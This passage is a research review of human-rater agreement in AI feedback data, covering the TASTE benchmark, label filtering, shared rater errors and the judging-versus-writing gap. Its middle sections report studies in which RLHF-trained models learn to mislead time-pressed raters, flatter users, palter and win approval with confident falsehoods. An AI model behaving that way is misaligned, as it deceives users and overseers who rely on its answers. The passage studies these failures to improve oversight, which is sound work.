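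Baig and colleagues tested their filters on the same judgments that produced the 77%, so a new set of proposals filtered in the same way might have a lower rate. They also collected judgments on 24 more questions, but from only four of the researchers and with proposals generated slightly differently. Agreement was much lower, and they left these questions out of the benchmark.

Selection is still a reasonable way to build the benchmark, because a test needs items with a defensible answer. But the 53% is a better starting point for estimating how much two researchers would agree about an arbitrary proposal.

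### Mistakes, expectations and priorities

Baig and colleagues transcribed the discussions and had a language model, Claude Fable 5, summarise the 129 disagreements and assign each a main cause.

| Main cause | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
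| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

A second reading, better writing, a literature search or clearer instructions could address the causes that make up 37% of the total. Doing the research could in principle settle disagreements that come from different expectations, but a ten-minute discussion could not. Disagreements that come from different weights may never be settled. In one discussion, a researcher favoured a proposal as a simple first step that others could build on, while a colleague thought it added nothing new. Each understood the other's reason, but both kept their original rankings.

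These figures suggest that repair could raise the agreement rate from 53% to roughly 70% at most. Before discussion, the researchers disagreed on 47% of comparisons, and about 17 of those 47 points had a repairable cause. The estimate is generous, because two people who have both read a proposal correctly may still disagree about it. The actual agreement rate after discussion, over all judgments, was 49%. Either the discussions corrected few of the mistakes, or correcting them did little to bring researchers closer to colleagues in other discussions.

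The causes differ from those in the chatbot datasets, where length and format were prominent. The proposals had a common structure and similar lengths, so raters had less to disagree about in style. In both studies, though, researchers or a language model had to infer the causes. A rater may give a respectable reason that isn't the real source of the preference, and the language model may have misunderstood the conversation.

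### How AI models scored on TASTE

The best model that Baig and colleagues tested, Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time. The lowest score was about 41%. On 92 pairs, a model that guessed would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts, so only Fable 5 scored above that range, and barely. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer, but other models did not consistently improve.

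Fable 5 did much better on pairs of proposals that answered different questions, where it was right 69% of the time. If that figure comes from the same test as the 60%, it must have been right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that answered the same question. The instructions told both researchers and models to judge the idea itself and not how well it fitted the question, but the models often relied on the question anyway, according to their explanations. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on these 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

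Baig and colleagues note that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. A score below 50% may be bad luck on so few pairs, or the model may reward qualities that the researchers marked down.

The model scored 60% working alone, while the people who scored 77% had discussed the proposals. Researchers working alone agreed with one another 53% of the time, but that figure covers all the proposals, not just the selected pairs. The benchmark therefore doesn't show how a researcher working alone would score.

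### What longer discussion achieves

The discussions for TASTE were short. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) describe a much longer one in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. They collected 951 critiques of positions in philosophy, politics, AI safety and other subjects, and rated each from 0 to 1 on qualities such as strength, correctness and clarity. They assume that people who disagree about whether a moral theory is true can still agree about whether an objection to it is good, so asking raters to judge the objection instead of the theory is a way to reduce disagreement.

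In a test, four people separately rated the same 52 critiques, and two others rated some of them. They then discussed their ratings for seven to eight hours over two meetings, and also in writing. Under the rules, they could change a score only for a reason to do with the critique, not merely because others disagreed.

The raters resolved nearly all the large disagreements, meaning that no two raters ended more than 0.3 apart. Raters with opposite views of one critique's conclusion came to agree closely about its strength. Three disagreements remained large. One was about the meaning of a text, and each side still found the other's reading implausible. Another was about how compelling an example was, and the third was about whether the position already accounted for the objection.

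The most common causes of large initial disagreements were different readings of a text and different standards for how much detail a critique needs. Raters often disagreed about correctness because someone had misjudged at a glance what share of the claims were true, and these disagreements were easy to fix. Cooper and colleagues measured how far each person's ratings were from the group's final average, combining the qualities into one number. The distances ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards.

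A second look may have achieved much of this without discussion. Before seeing the others' ratings, Emery Cooper rechecked most of her own, with language models' ratings available for comparison. Her distance from the final average fell from 0.123 to 0.077. She found rereading helped much more than the models' ratings did. Some of her first ratings followed earlier versions of the instructions, so part of the improvement may come from applying the newer ones.

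Long discussion also takes a lot of raters' time. If the four main raters attended both meetings throughout, they spent at least half an hour of working time per critique, on top of the original rating. A project that needs tens of thousands of comparisons can't spend that long on each one, but it could give a second reading to the items raters disagreed on.

### Insight or conformity

In the summarization project of Stiennon and colleagues, discussion among the researchers raised agreement further, to about 95%. People may agree after a discussion because one of them noticed a mistake or because one of them gave way, and the agreement rate is the same in both cases.

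Suppose that two raters are each right 84% of the time and therefore agree on 73% of comparisons. They discuss the other 27% until they agree on a verdict. The table shows what happens if the more forceful rater prevails, whether right or wrong, and if the rater who was right prevails 90% of the time.

| Who prevails | Agreement with each other | Accuracy | Agreement with another pair that did the same |
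|---|---|---|---|
| The more forceful rater | 100% | 84% | 73% |
| Usually the rater who was right | 100% | 95% | 90% |

A researcher without an answer key can distinguish the two cases by comparing the judgments of people from separate discussions. Of the three projects, only TASTE did this. It found no gain in agreement across all judgments, so there is no sign that short discussions brought researchers closer to a shared truth. The gain among confident judgments is more encouraging, but some or all of it may come from people better judging when to be confident.

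Neither Stiennon and colleagues nor Cooper and colleagues report a comparison with a second group that had held its own discussion. In the philosophical project, the rule against giving way without a reason makes conformity less likely, and the three remaining disagreements show that raters could keep their positions. But four of the six raters were working on the same project and may have shared assumptions that none of the six would challenge. Another group of philosophers could have reached different scores after eight hours of discussion.

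Discussion creates another problem for training data. When two people have talked and agreed on a verdict, their two labels contain little more information than one, and reliability calculated from those labels will be too high. Cooper and colleagues and Baig and colleagues therefore kept the original judgments alongside the revised ones, so later users can see how much people agreed before they talked.

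### Filtering the labels

Developers can also drop the labels affected by disagreement instead of trying to resolve it. Filtering by confidence or agreement almost always makes the remaining labels look better. In the summarization project, however, filtering the training data generally made the reward model less accurate.

Filtering out labels that raters were unsure about can lose information, even when the reward model can't distinguish them from confident ones. Suppose a developer has 1,000 labels on different pairs. Raters were sure about 200 of them and were right 90% of the time. They were unsure about the other 800 and were right 65% of the time. By the earlier formula for information per label, the confident labels contain about 106 bits in total and the unsure ones about 53, so dropping the unsure labels discards a third of the information. If the reward model can't distinguish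 the two groups, it has to treat every label as 70% reliable. The full set then provides 119 bits, still more than the confident labels alone.

The result reverses if the unsure labels are close to guesses. If raters were right on only 55% of those 800, mixing them with the others would reduce the total to 42 bits, and the developer would do much better to keep only the confident labels. The less confident judgments in TASTE, which matched other researchers' about half the time, may be close to guesses, but those in the summarization project evidently were not.

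Stiennon and colleagues did filter the labels they used to choose between finished reward models. For each rater, they estimated the confidence level above which the rater would agree with the researchers 80% of the time, and kept only the labels above that level. A wrong label in a test set can make the better of two reward models look worse, so removing doubtful labels makes more sense for a test than for training.

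Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, tested filtering by agreement on videos of a simulated figure. People watched pairs of short videos and chose the one in which the figure stood, walked or ran better. Fifty people judged each pair, and the majority vote became the label. The researchers then trained reward models on 100 pairs chosen in three ways, and used each model to train the figure. A score of 1 means that the figure did as well as one trained on the task's true reward.

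| Training pairs | Standing | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Most agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Least agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Random pairs gave better results than the pairs with the most agreement on two of the three tasks, and on the third the difference was within the normal variation between runs. The pairs with the least agreement gave the worst results every time, so agreement was still related to the value of a label. One likely reason selecting for high agreement didn't help is that people agree most about obvious cases, and 100 obvious cases leave out the finer distinctions that the reward model also has to learn.

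The experiment is only a rough guide to training on text. Each label was the majority vote of fifty people, which had already removed most of the random error, so filtering had less to remove than it would with one rater per comparison. There were also only 173 usable pairs, so 27 were in both the most agreed and the least agreed sets.

Metcalf and colleagues also tracked agreement during training. In the first round, when the figure moved almost at random, Fleiss' kappa was only about 0.1. Yet the majority labels from that round trained the figure better than error-free labels calculated from the true reward, perhaps because people could call a tie when neither movement was good. By the last round, kappa had risen to 0.45, but the figures trained on human labels had fallen behind those trained on calculated labels.

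## Can raters agree and still be wrong?

Raters who never confer can still make the same mistake for the same reason, and their agreement then makes them look more accurate than they are. By Einhorn's arithmetic, frequent disagreement rules out high accuracy, but agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, since two raters who always agree may both be wrong. James's claim that the consistency of human judgments determines the validity of datasets is therefore only partly true.

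### A mistake that most raters share

Suppose raters compare pairs of answers, and one answer in each pair is better. On 70% of the pairs, each rater independently picks the better answer with probability 0.9. On the other 30%, the worse answer has an attractive feature, such as a confident tone or an invented citation, and 90% of raters pick it.

On the ordinary pairs, two raters agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. On the misleading pairs, they also agree with probability 0.82, mostly because both are wrong. The overall agreement rate is therefore 82%. The formula for independent errors converts this to an accuracy of 90%, but the true accuracy is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66%.

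| Raters who vote on each pair | Accuracy if errors were independent | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 66.0% |
| 3 | 97% | 68.9% |
| 5 | 99% | 69.7% |
| No limit | 100% | 70.0% |

Adding raters barely helps, because a larger panel is more likely to be right on the ordinary pairs but wrong on the misleading ones. If the majority is right with probability q on an ordinary pair and 1 − q on a misleading one, overall accuracy is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q, which can't exceed 70%. Keeping only the pairs on which two raters agree doesn't help much either. About 70% of those labels are right, compared with 99% if the raters' errors were independent.

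*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) calls such errors systematic, because they push labels in a consistent direction, unlike the random errors that voting can remove.

Training can make the problem worse. A reward model that learns from these labels will give high scores to answers with the attractive feature, and reinforcement learning will then make such answers more common. If the share of misleading pairs rises from 30% to 50%, agreement stays at 82% while accuracy falls to 50%, so a developer who tracked only agreement would not notice the decline.

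### Dead links, confident wording and persuasive falsehoods

A dead link is about the simplest example of a feature that can mislead raters in the same way. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected comparisons from people who chatted with a model and chose the better of two replies at each turn. The instructions explained that lying isn't helpful, but the raters still often preferred replies with web addresses that didn't work, presumably because few of them clicked the links.

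Bai and colleagues then tested their reward model on comparisons for which they had already decided the better answer. It scored the better answer higher in 86% of them but was confidently wrong on three. In all three, the better answer was an admission of ignorance and the worse one was well written but subtly wrong or misleading. In the most extreme case, a user asks how US presidential elections work. One reply suggests a web search. The other explains the Electoral College fluently but gives the number of electors as 270 and the number needed to win as 250, instead of 538 and 270. The reward model scored the second reply much higher. Researchers had written that reply by hand, and the reward model had trained only on text by language models, so unfamiliar material may explain part of the failure.

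Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, 2023) tested how confident wording affects human raters. They had five language models write 1,500 answers, with hidden instructions to make some sound authoritative and others unsure. Crowdworkers marked the errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 answers. The crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was wider for assertive answers and narrower for cautious ones. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, but the crowdworkers reported more.

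In a related experiment, crowdworkers' agreement about factual errors was 0.64 on Gwet's AC1, which Hosking and colleagues call good. AC1 tends to be high when most answers have no error, but raters still seem able to agree fairly well about factual errors while missing some of them. The researchers' own labels are an imperfect standard for checking the raters, since the researchers knew what they expected to find. A second group of raters gave only overall scores. Factual errors lowered these scores much less than refusals did, which matters because reward models usually learn from overall preferences.

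*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether raters prefer the truth to a persuasive falsehood. For each of 266 common misconceptions, a language model wrote a truthful correction and a persuasive defence of the misconception. The defence was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. Five people judged each pair, giving 1,330 comparisons, and were told not to look anything up. They usually preferred the truth, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. On the hardest, the reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the falsehood higher 45% of the time.

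Part of the decline may come from errors in the answer key. Sharma and colleagues ranked difficulty by how probable Claude 2 considered each statement, so any true statement would tend to rank among the hardest. They acknowledge that a few may be true, and the hardest group includes the claim that vegan diets can prevent chronic disease, which is at least debatable.

Holding the misconceptions was not part of these raters' task, so the experiment tests persuasion more than flattery. To study flattery, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons from Bai and colleagues' data, in which people judged replies to their own messages. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features. Agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which reply people chose, although no single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also made a reply more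 likely to be chosen.

Sharma and colleagues suggest combining more people's preferences as one remedy, but that would backfire on misconceptions that most people believe.

### Wrong answers that pass a quick check

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) measured how often people accept a model's wrong answers before and after the model trains on a reward meant to imitate human judgment. In a reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on inputs they chose.

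| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, votes from Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, passing two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models' answers were barely more accurate, but raters approved of them more often. In the first reading condition, raters were wrong about 58.5% of these answers, which is worse than chance. Readers used the full three minutes both before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so the raters had not become lazier.

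The programming task also shows that much of the raters' agreement had nothing to do with correctness. Two people's ratings of the same program correlated at 0.63, but a person's rating correlated at only 0.49 with whether the program was correct. If correctness were all that two raters' judgments had in common, their ratings would correlate at 0.49² = 0.24, so something else must account for the remaining 0.39.

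One likely reason the raters agreed is how they tested programs. In a pilot study, raters tried an average of 2.4 simple inputs per program. Whether a program passed the two easiest tests correlated with human ratings at 0.59, almost as strongly as another person's rating did. Some of the remaining agreement may be reasonable, because the answer key treats a program that fails one of 34 tests the same as one that fails all of them.

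In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that ordinary training produced these misleading answers. They found that the code cut the reading passages so short that the model couldn't have worked out the answer to 86–88% of the questions. The reward models never received the passage. A model trained this way can learn little except how to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages in one of the three settings and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% with the original setup.

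*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who argue that many companies also have to shorten texts and that a reward model that isn't given the passage is like a rater who has no time to check a long source.

The critique seriously weakens the paper's evidence about how models come to mislead people. It matters less for the paper's findings about raters, who could read the whole passage and still accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so we don't know how often people would accept the mistakes of a properly trained model.

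### Flattery in newer studies

Later experiments have also found that approval can rise while honesty falls. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%. The same training increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true.

People who talk to a flattering chatbot often rate it well. In two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the flattering chatbot's responses 9% higher in quality than those of a non-flattering version, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6%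 chose to continue with the flattering one.

But more flattery doesn't always win more approval. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make decisions in tasks such as investing and forecasting, some of them after talking to a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if the argument supported the user's first inclination. Participants found a second version, with a gap of 59 points, less useful and less enjoyable.

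Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found a similar pattern with GPT-5.4-mini. They compared an ordinary version of the model with versions told to be objective, mildly flattering or strongly flattering. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the strongly flattering version 8.7%. About 400 people then discussed policy with one of the versions or got its feedback on their emails. They rated the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and the flattering versions about the same as the ordinary one.

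These results are consistent with each other if ordinary chatbots already flatter people about as much as people like, so that removing flattery lowers approval and adding more doesn't raise it. The ratings from Naveed and Fain's participants show that user satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a model will stick to a correct answer. But the participants never saw the test questions, so we can't conclude from their ratings that they preferred falsehoods.

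None of these experiments measured whether different people agreed about the same reply. Flattery doesn't necessarily raise agreement, because a reply that endorses a user's politics will please raters who share them and annoy those who don't. Flattery creates false agreement when most raters hold the same mistaken belief or like the same warm tone.

### How to check accuracy separately

The most direct way to check whether raters are right is to mix in items with known answers. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports such a check alongside agreement. Three trained raters scored each answer, and a more experienced team separately scored a random sample of 210. The raters matched the experienced team 91% of the time on average, and all three gave the same score on 81% of items.

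Comparing agreement with accuracy can reveal shared error. If the right answer is the most popular one on every item, agreement between two raters can't exceed their average accuracy, because the chance that two raters agree on an item is never higher than the share of raters who choose its most popular answer. Agreement above accuracy therefore means that a wrong answer is the most popular one on some items. In the worked example, agreement is 82% and accuracy is 66%, so the comparison would reveal the problem. In *Play Favorites*, raters were unanimous on 81% of items, which means that two raters agreed at most 87% of the time, below the 91% accuracy. The comparison shows no sign of shared error there, but it can miss a small number of misleading items. It would also miss any mistake that the experienced team made too, since both teams followed the same guidelines.

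Some items with known answers are too easy to test raters' judgment well. Hosking and colleagues included answers that belonged to a different question, and raters scored these lower than the genuine answer more than 97% of the time. This shows that the raters were paying attention, but not that they could spot a wrong date. They also rated the misplaced answers as less factual, although they were no less accurate, so a bad overall impression seems to have affected the raters' judgment of accuracy.

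A researcher can set a harder test by pairing sound answers, one polished and one plain, then planting a mistake in the polished answer in half the pairs and in the plain answer in the rest. Raters who check the facts will do about equally well on both halves. Raters who prefer polish will do well when the plain answer contains the mistake and badly when the polished one does. With 100 planted errors, the margin of error on overall accuracy is about nine percentage points. The mistakes should resemble those that models really make, or the test may be too easy.

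Researchers can evaluate advice by measuring what happens when people use it. Naveed and Fain had participants revise their emails after receiving feedback, then had a language model grade the drafts with no indication of which version of the chatbot had helped. The final emails were about equally good, although participants had been less satisfied with the objective version. In Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks with correct answers, talking to the ordinary chatbot made decisions slightly more accurate despite its flattery. These outcomes don't depend on whether anyone liked the advice, but they also reflect the user's skill and effort, so small differences between models are hard to detect.

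Another option is to compare hurried raters with people who have far more time. The answer key for Wen and colleagues' reading task came from three to five people who read the passages without a time limit. If hurried raters agree with one another much more than with slower readers, they are probably relying on the same shortcuts. Slower readers can also share mistakes, so their answers are a better standard but not proof.

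An AI judge is a weaker check than it may seem, because it may have learned the raters' preferences. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a method for deciding whether a language model can replace human annotators, includes simulations in which the model and the annotators have the same bias. In the worked example, an AI judge that made the same mistakes as a typical rater would agree with people 82% of the time but be right 66% of the time.

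### When preference is the only standard

In many comparisons, the right answer is whatever people prefer. If nearly everyone who wants a poem about a goldfish prefers the version in couplets, a developer who trains on that preference has made no mistake. The same is true of most questions of tone and style, provided the raters are the people the output is for or share their tastes.

Stable differences between raters are one sign of such a case. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) concludes from a case study that these differences make it harder to defend the idea of a single shared truth.

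A preference can still rest on a false belief. Someone who prefers an answer because it cites sources will probably change their mind if they learn that the links are dead. Researchers can test this by telling raters what they missed and asking them to choose again. They should also give some raters an irrelevant correction, because people may change their answer just to be agreeable. If raters keep their choice once they know the facts, researchers have a much better case for treating it as a matter of taste.

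The people who chose to keep talking to the flattering AI often said that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Their choice is therefore good evidence of which AI they wanted to talk to, but weak evidence of which one advised them well. It also may not be a good guide to what they would want later, since the same paper reports that flattering AI made contact with other people feel more effortful and less satisfying over time.

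Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the order of the answers can influence the result when people have no preference. Suppose raters like two poems equally, but 70% of them pick whichever they see first. If everyone sees the poems in the same order, two raters will agree 58% of the time. Shuffling the order separately for each rater brings agreement back to 50%.

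## What does low agreement imply about the gap between judging and producing?

Low agreement between raters is weak evidence about whether people judge work better than they produce it. AI safety researchers, for example, agreed on 53% of their judgments for TASTE, little more often than chance. One could argue that they must therefore judge such work poorly, so their comparisons have no advantage over demonstrations and a developer might as well pay them to write examples for a model to imitate.

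Low agreement between raters does not by itself show that people are no better at judging work than at producing it. Raters can disagree for reasons other than poor judgment. Even when their judgment is poor, agreement is evidence only about how well they judge, not how well they produce. Someone who picks the better of two research proposals 60% of the time is a weak judge but may be an even weaker author. We can't tell without knowing how good that person's own proposals are.

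Whatever causes the disagreement will probably affect demonstrations too. Raters who want different things from an answer will write different answers, and a model that imitates them all will learn a mixture. Raters who overlook a kind of flaw are likely to leave it in their own work. Stiennon and colleagues add that ordinary training on demonstrations rewards a model for reproducing poor ones as well as good ones, and doesn't distinguish inventing a fact from choosing a different synonym.

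### Four readings of low agreement

| Why raters agree little | What it implies for the gap | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The outputs are about equally good | Choosing gains little here, but the same raters may gain a lot when outputs vary more | Agreement rises when the same raters compare outputs of clearly different quality |
| Raters miss flaws | The gap is small for such flaws, and negative if flawed outputs look better | Accuracy is low on pairs with planted errors or known outcomes |
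| Raters have no shared standard | Each rater may judge well by their own standard, but the group has no single gap | Raters repeat their own choices much more often than they match one another's |
| Raters are careless | The measured gap understates what these raters could achieve | Raters contradict themselves even on easy pairs, and improve with more time or better pay |

Careless raters will contradict their earlier choices, and so will careful raters when the two options are about equally good, but careful raters will become consistent when the pairs get easier. Missed flaws are harder to diagnose, because a rater who is always misled by polished writing is perfectly consistent.

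Most datasets probably contain a mixture of these causes, as TASTE does.

### How much a weak judge can gain

The normal model shows how much quality a rater gains by choosing. If a perfect judge takes the better of two randomly drawn outputs, its quality is on average 0.564 standard deviations above the mean. (The exact figure is 1/√π.) A real rater sees quality mixed with error. For a rater with reliability ρ, perceived and true quality have a correlation of √ρ, so

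expected gain = 0.564 · √ρ standard deviations of quality.

When raters agree on 73% of comparisons, ρ is 0.66 and one rater achieves 81% of a perfect judge's gain. At 53% agreement, ρ is 0.09 and one rater still achieves 31%. The last column of the table shows the gain when a rater reads sixteen outputs and picks the one that seems best.

| Agreement rate | Share of a perfect judge's gain | Gain from choosing one of two | Gain from choosing one of sixteen |
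|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 31% | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| 61% | 58% | 0.33 | 1.03 |
| 73% | 81% | 0.46 | 1.44 |
| 84% | 94% | 0.53 | 1.65 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.56 | 1.77 |

A rater from the weakest group who chooses among sixteen outputs gains about as much as a perfect judge who chooses between two. The gain falls less than the agreement rate because raters make most of their mistakes on close pairs, where the wrong choice is only slightly worse than the right one.

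Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, define the generation–verification gap as this gain: the average quality of the output a judge selects, minus the average quality of a single output. For a choice between two, they prove that

gap = spread × skill.

Spread is the average difference in quality between two outputs. Skill is the fraction of the time the judge picks the better output, minus one half, with each pair weighted by its difference in quality. The gap is zero if the outputs are all equally good or the judge can't tell them apart, and negative if the judge tends to prefer worse outputs. In the normal model, skill is √ρ/2, so it ranges from 0 for a judge who picks at random to ½ for a perfect judge.

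By this definition, the argument from low agreement gets the direction wrong. If raters agree on 53% of comparisons because they perceive quality only faintly, they have a small positive gap. But the definition is easy to meet, because it requires only that choosing improve on a random draw. Any judge who is better than chance will meet it if the outputs vary.

A developer choosing between comparisons and demonstrations needs to know how the output a rater selects compares with what the rater would have written. Suppose a person writes, on average, one standard deviation better than a model's drafts. To do better by choosing than by writing, a rater from a group with 73% agreement would need six drafts to choose from, while one from a group with 53% agreement would need more than a thousand. But if the person writes only as well as the model's average draft, two drafts are enough in both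 cases. The advantage of choosing over writing depends heavily on how well the person writes, which agreement rates don't measure.

These figures depend on the normal model's assumptions, including independent errors and outputs drawn at random from one population. They also assume that raters agree only because they perceive the same quality. If tastes differ, the formula measures the gain by the group's average taste, and each person's gain may be larger when measured by their own taste.

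### What training on noisy comparisons achieved

In the summarization project, Stiennon and colleagues trained models on comparisons from raters who agreed about 73% of the time. Raters preferred summaries from one of these models, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those by the posts' own authors 61% of the time. They preferred summaries from a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate the authors' summaries, 43% of the time. A perfect imitator would be preferred half the time, so the larger model was already near the limit of plain imitation, and the smaller one exceeded that limit.

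Some of the improvement came from length, since the models trained on comparisons wrote longer summaries. After a correction for length, raters still preferred a 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to the authors' about 65% of the time. They also gave 7 out of 7 to 45% of that model's summaries, 23% of the authors', and 20% of those from a model of the same size trained by imitation.

Resemblance to a human demonstration was a poor guide to quality. ROUGE, a standard automatic measure, scores a summary by its overlap with a human-written one. It matched raters' preferences about 57% of the time on summaries from models trained to imitate human-written ones, but only about 50% of the time on those from models trained on comparisons. When Stiennon and colleagues selected summaries by ROUGE score, quality peaked sooner and at a lower level than when they selected by the reward model's scores.

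Reddit users, not the raters, wrote the demonstrations, so these results don't show that the raters judged better than they could write. Fewer than a quarter of those summaries earned the highest mark, so skilled writers might have provided much better examples to imitate. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that they did not collect an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations, because their comparisons had already taken thousands of hours of raters' time.

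Ouyang and colleagues come closer to testing the gap, because the same team of about 40 contractors wrote demonstrations, ranked answers and evaluated the results. InstructGPT, the finished model, beat a 175-billion-parameter model trained on demonstrations alone in 73.4% of comparisons (±2 points). The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

Under the normal model, a 73.4% win rate means that training raised average quality by roughly 1.1 standard deviations, if the answers in the evaluation varied about as much as those behind the agreement rate. A single contractor choosing between two answers would gain only 0.46 standard deviations, and would have to pick the best of seven to match the gain from training.

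But InstructGPT had learned from demonstrations before it learned from comparisons, so it had more data than the model trained only on demonstrations. The contractors wrote or reviewed demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and then ranked answers to about 33,000. More demonstrations might have closed part of the difference between the two models. The contractors also judged the outcome by their own standards, so any mistake they shared would count as an improvement.

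Ouyang and colleagues report that on tasks where an answer should use only the information provided, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases and GPT-3 in 41%. GPT-3 was trained on neither the contractors' demonstrations nor their comparisons, so this result doesn't show which kind of data helped.

### Why more data cures noise and not shared error

A reward model can be more reliable than any one of its raters because independent errors largely cancel over tens of thousands of comparisons. It can also score far more outputs than people could read. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike (2022) says that about 50,000 human comparisons guided some 300,000 training attempts for InstructGPT.

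To test what their reward models had learned, Stiennon and colleagues asked raters to improve summaries with minimal edits. A separate group of people preferred the edited versions 84.1% of the time, and the larger reward model scored them higher 82.8% of the time. When the researchers swapped the people's roles in a summary, the reward model scored the correct version higher 97.2% of the time. Training on judgments from raters who agreed on 72% of comparisons had taught the model to detect who did what to whom.

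More labels can't remove a mistake that raters share, and the normal model shows how much such a mistake costs. Let v be the share of raters' common variation that reflects quality, and let the rest reflect a liking for some unrelated feature, such as length. A rater then achieves

√(ρ · v)

of a perfect judge's gain. With 73% agreement and v = ½, that is 58% instead of 81%. An unlimited number of raters raises ρ to 1 but leaves v unchanged, so the result never exceeds 71%.

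Choosing from more outputs has a similar limit. In this example, each standard deviation of quality gained comes with an extra standard deviation of length. That may be harmless at first, but if very long answers are worse, choosing from even more outputs will eventually lower quality while approval keeps rising.

Reward models also make their own mistakes. As Stiennon and colleagues trained models harder against an early reward model, raters liked the summaries more at first and then less, and the reward model's scores eventually became negatively correlated with human preferences. Raters could still tell that the summaries had become worse, so new comparisons from them could have corrected the reward model, though not an error that all the raters made.

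The larger reward model was more biased toward longer summaries than the raters were. When an edit improved a summary by making it shorter, people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the model preferred it only 62.6% of the time.

### The case that judging is generally easier

Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team behind InstructGPT, thinks evaluating is easier than generating in most areas of life. Spectators can see who is winning a football match they couldn't play in. Buyers compare phones they could never build, and employers assess their staff without redoing the work. Computer scientists widely believe that many problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find.

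Leike also applies the principle to research, starting from how often reviewers agree. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, tested its reviewing by having separate committees decide on the same papers. The committees agreed on acceptance or rejection 77% of the time, which Leike calls much higher than the 70–80% agreement among raters of OpenAI's models. Leike estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, with four reviewers each spending three hours.

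The figures don't support that comparison. The 77% is within the range for OpenAI's raters, and more of it may be due to chance, because conferences reject most papers. If each committee accepted a quarter of the papers at random, the committees would agree on 62.5% of them, so 77% agreement would correspond to a kappa of only 0.39. Balanced comparisons with 70–80% agreement have kappas of 0.4 to 0.6.

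Leike also cites 94% agreement on papers chosen for special presentation. If that figure covers all submissions, most of the agreement could be due to chance because so few papers are chosen, as with the 94% agreement in *Remote Labor Index*.

The 77% suggests that a few hours of reading can recover some of the differences between papers, as Leike maintains. Reviewing is easier than writing in the sense that it takes about a hundredth of the time, but that alone doesn't show that reviewers judge papers better than they could write them. Leike limits the conclusion to the task of writing a paper that NeurIPS accepts.

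Leike also makes an argument that does not depend on agreement. If research on AI alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) were no easier to evaluate than to produce, a human researcher who solved the problem without AI couldn't convince anyone else, and every company would have to find the solution again for itself. The history of science partly supports this argument. Researchers do adopt one another's discoveries, but often because experiments have settled the matter rather than because reviewers recognised a good idea on reading it.

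A judge can also reject anything doubtful, an option an author lacks. A developer who is unsure whether a piece of code is safe can send it back and ask for a simpler version. Judges can also get help. Leike reports that people who read a model's critiques found 50% more flaws than people working alone. If raters disagree because they miss flaws, such help could widen the gap by improving their judgment without making them better authors.

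Motwani and colleagues provide the most direct experimental evidence, although it concerns models. They had two small language models write several stories for each prompt, compare all the stories in pairs, and select the one that won most often. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, then compared the selected stories with single attempts. It preferred the selected stories more than half the time, even with only two to choose from. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for the 8-billion-parameter model than for the 4-billion one.

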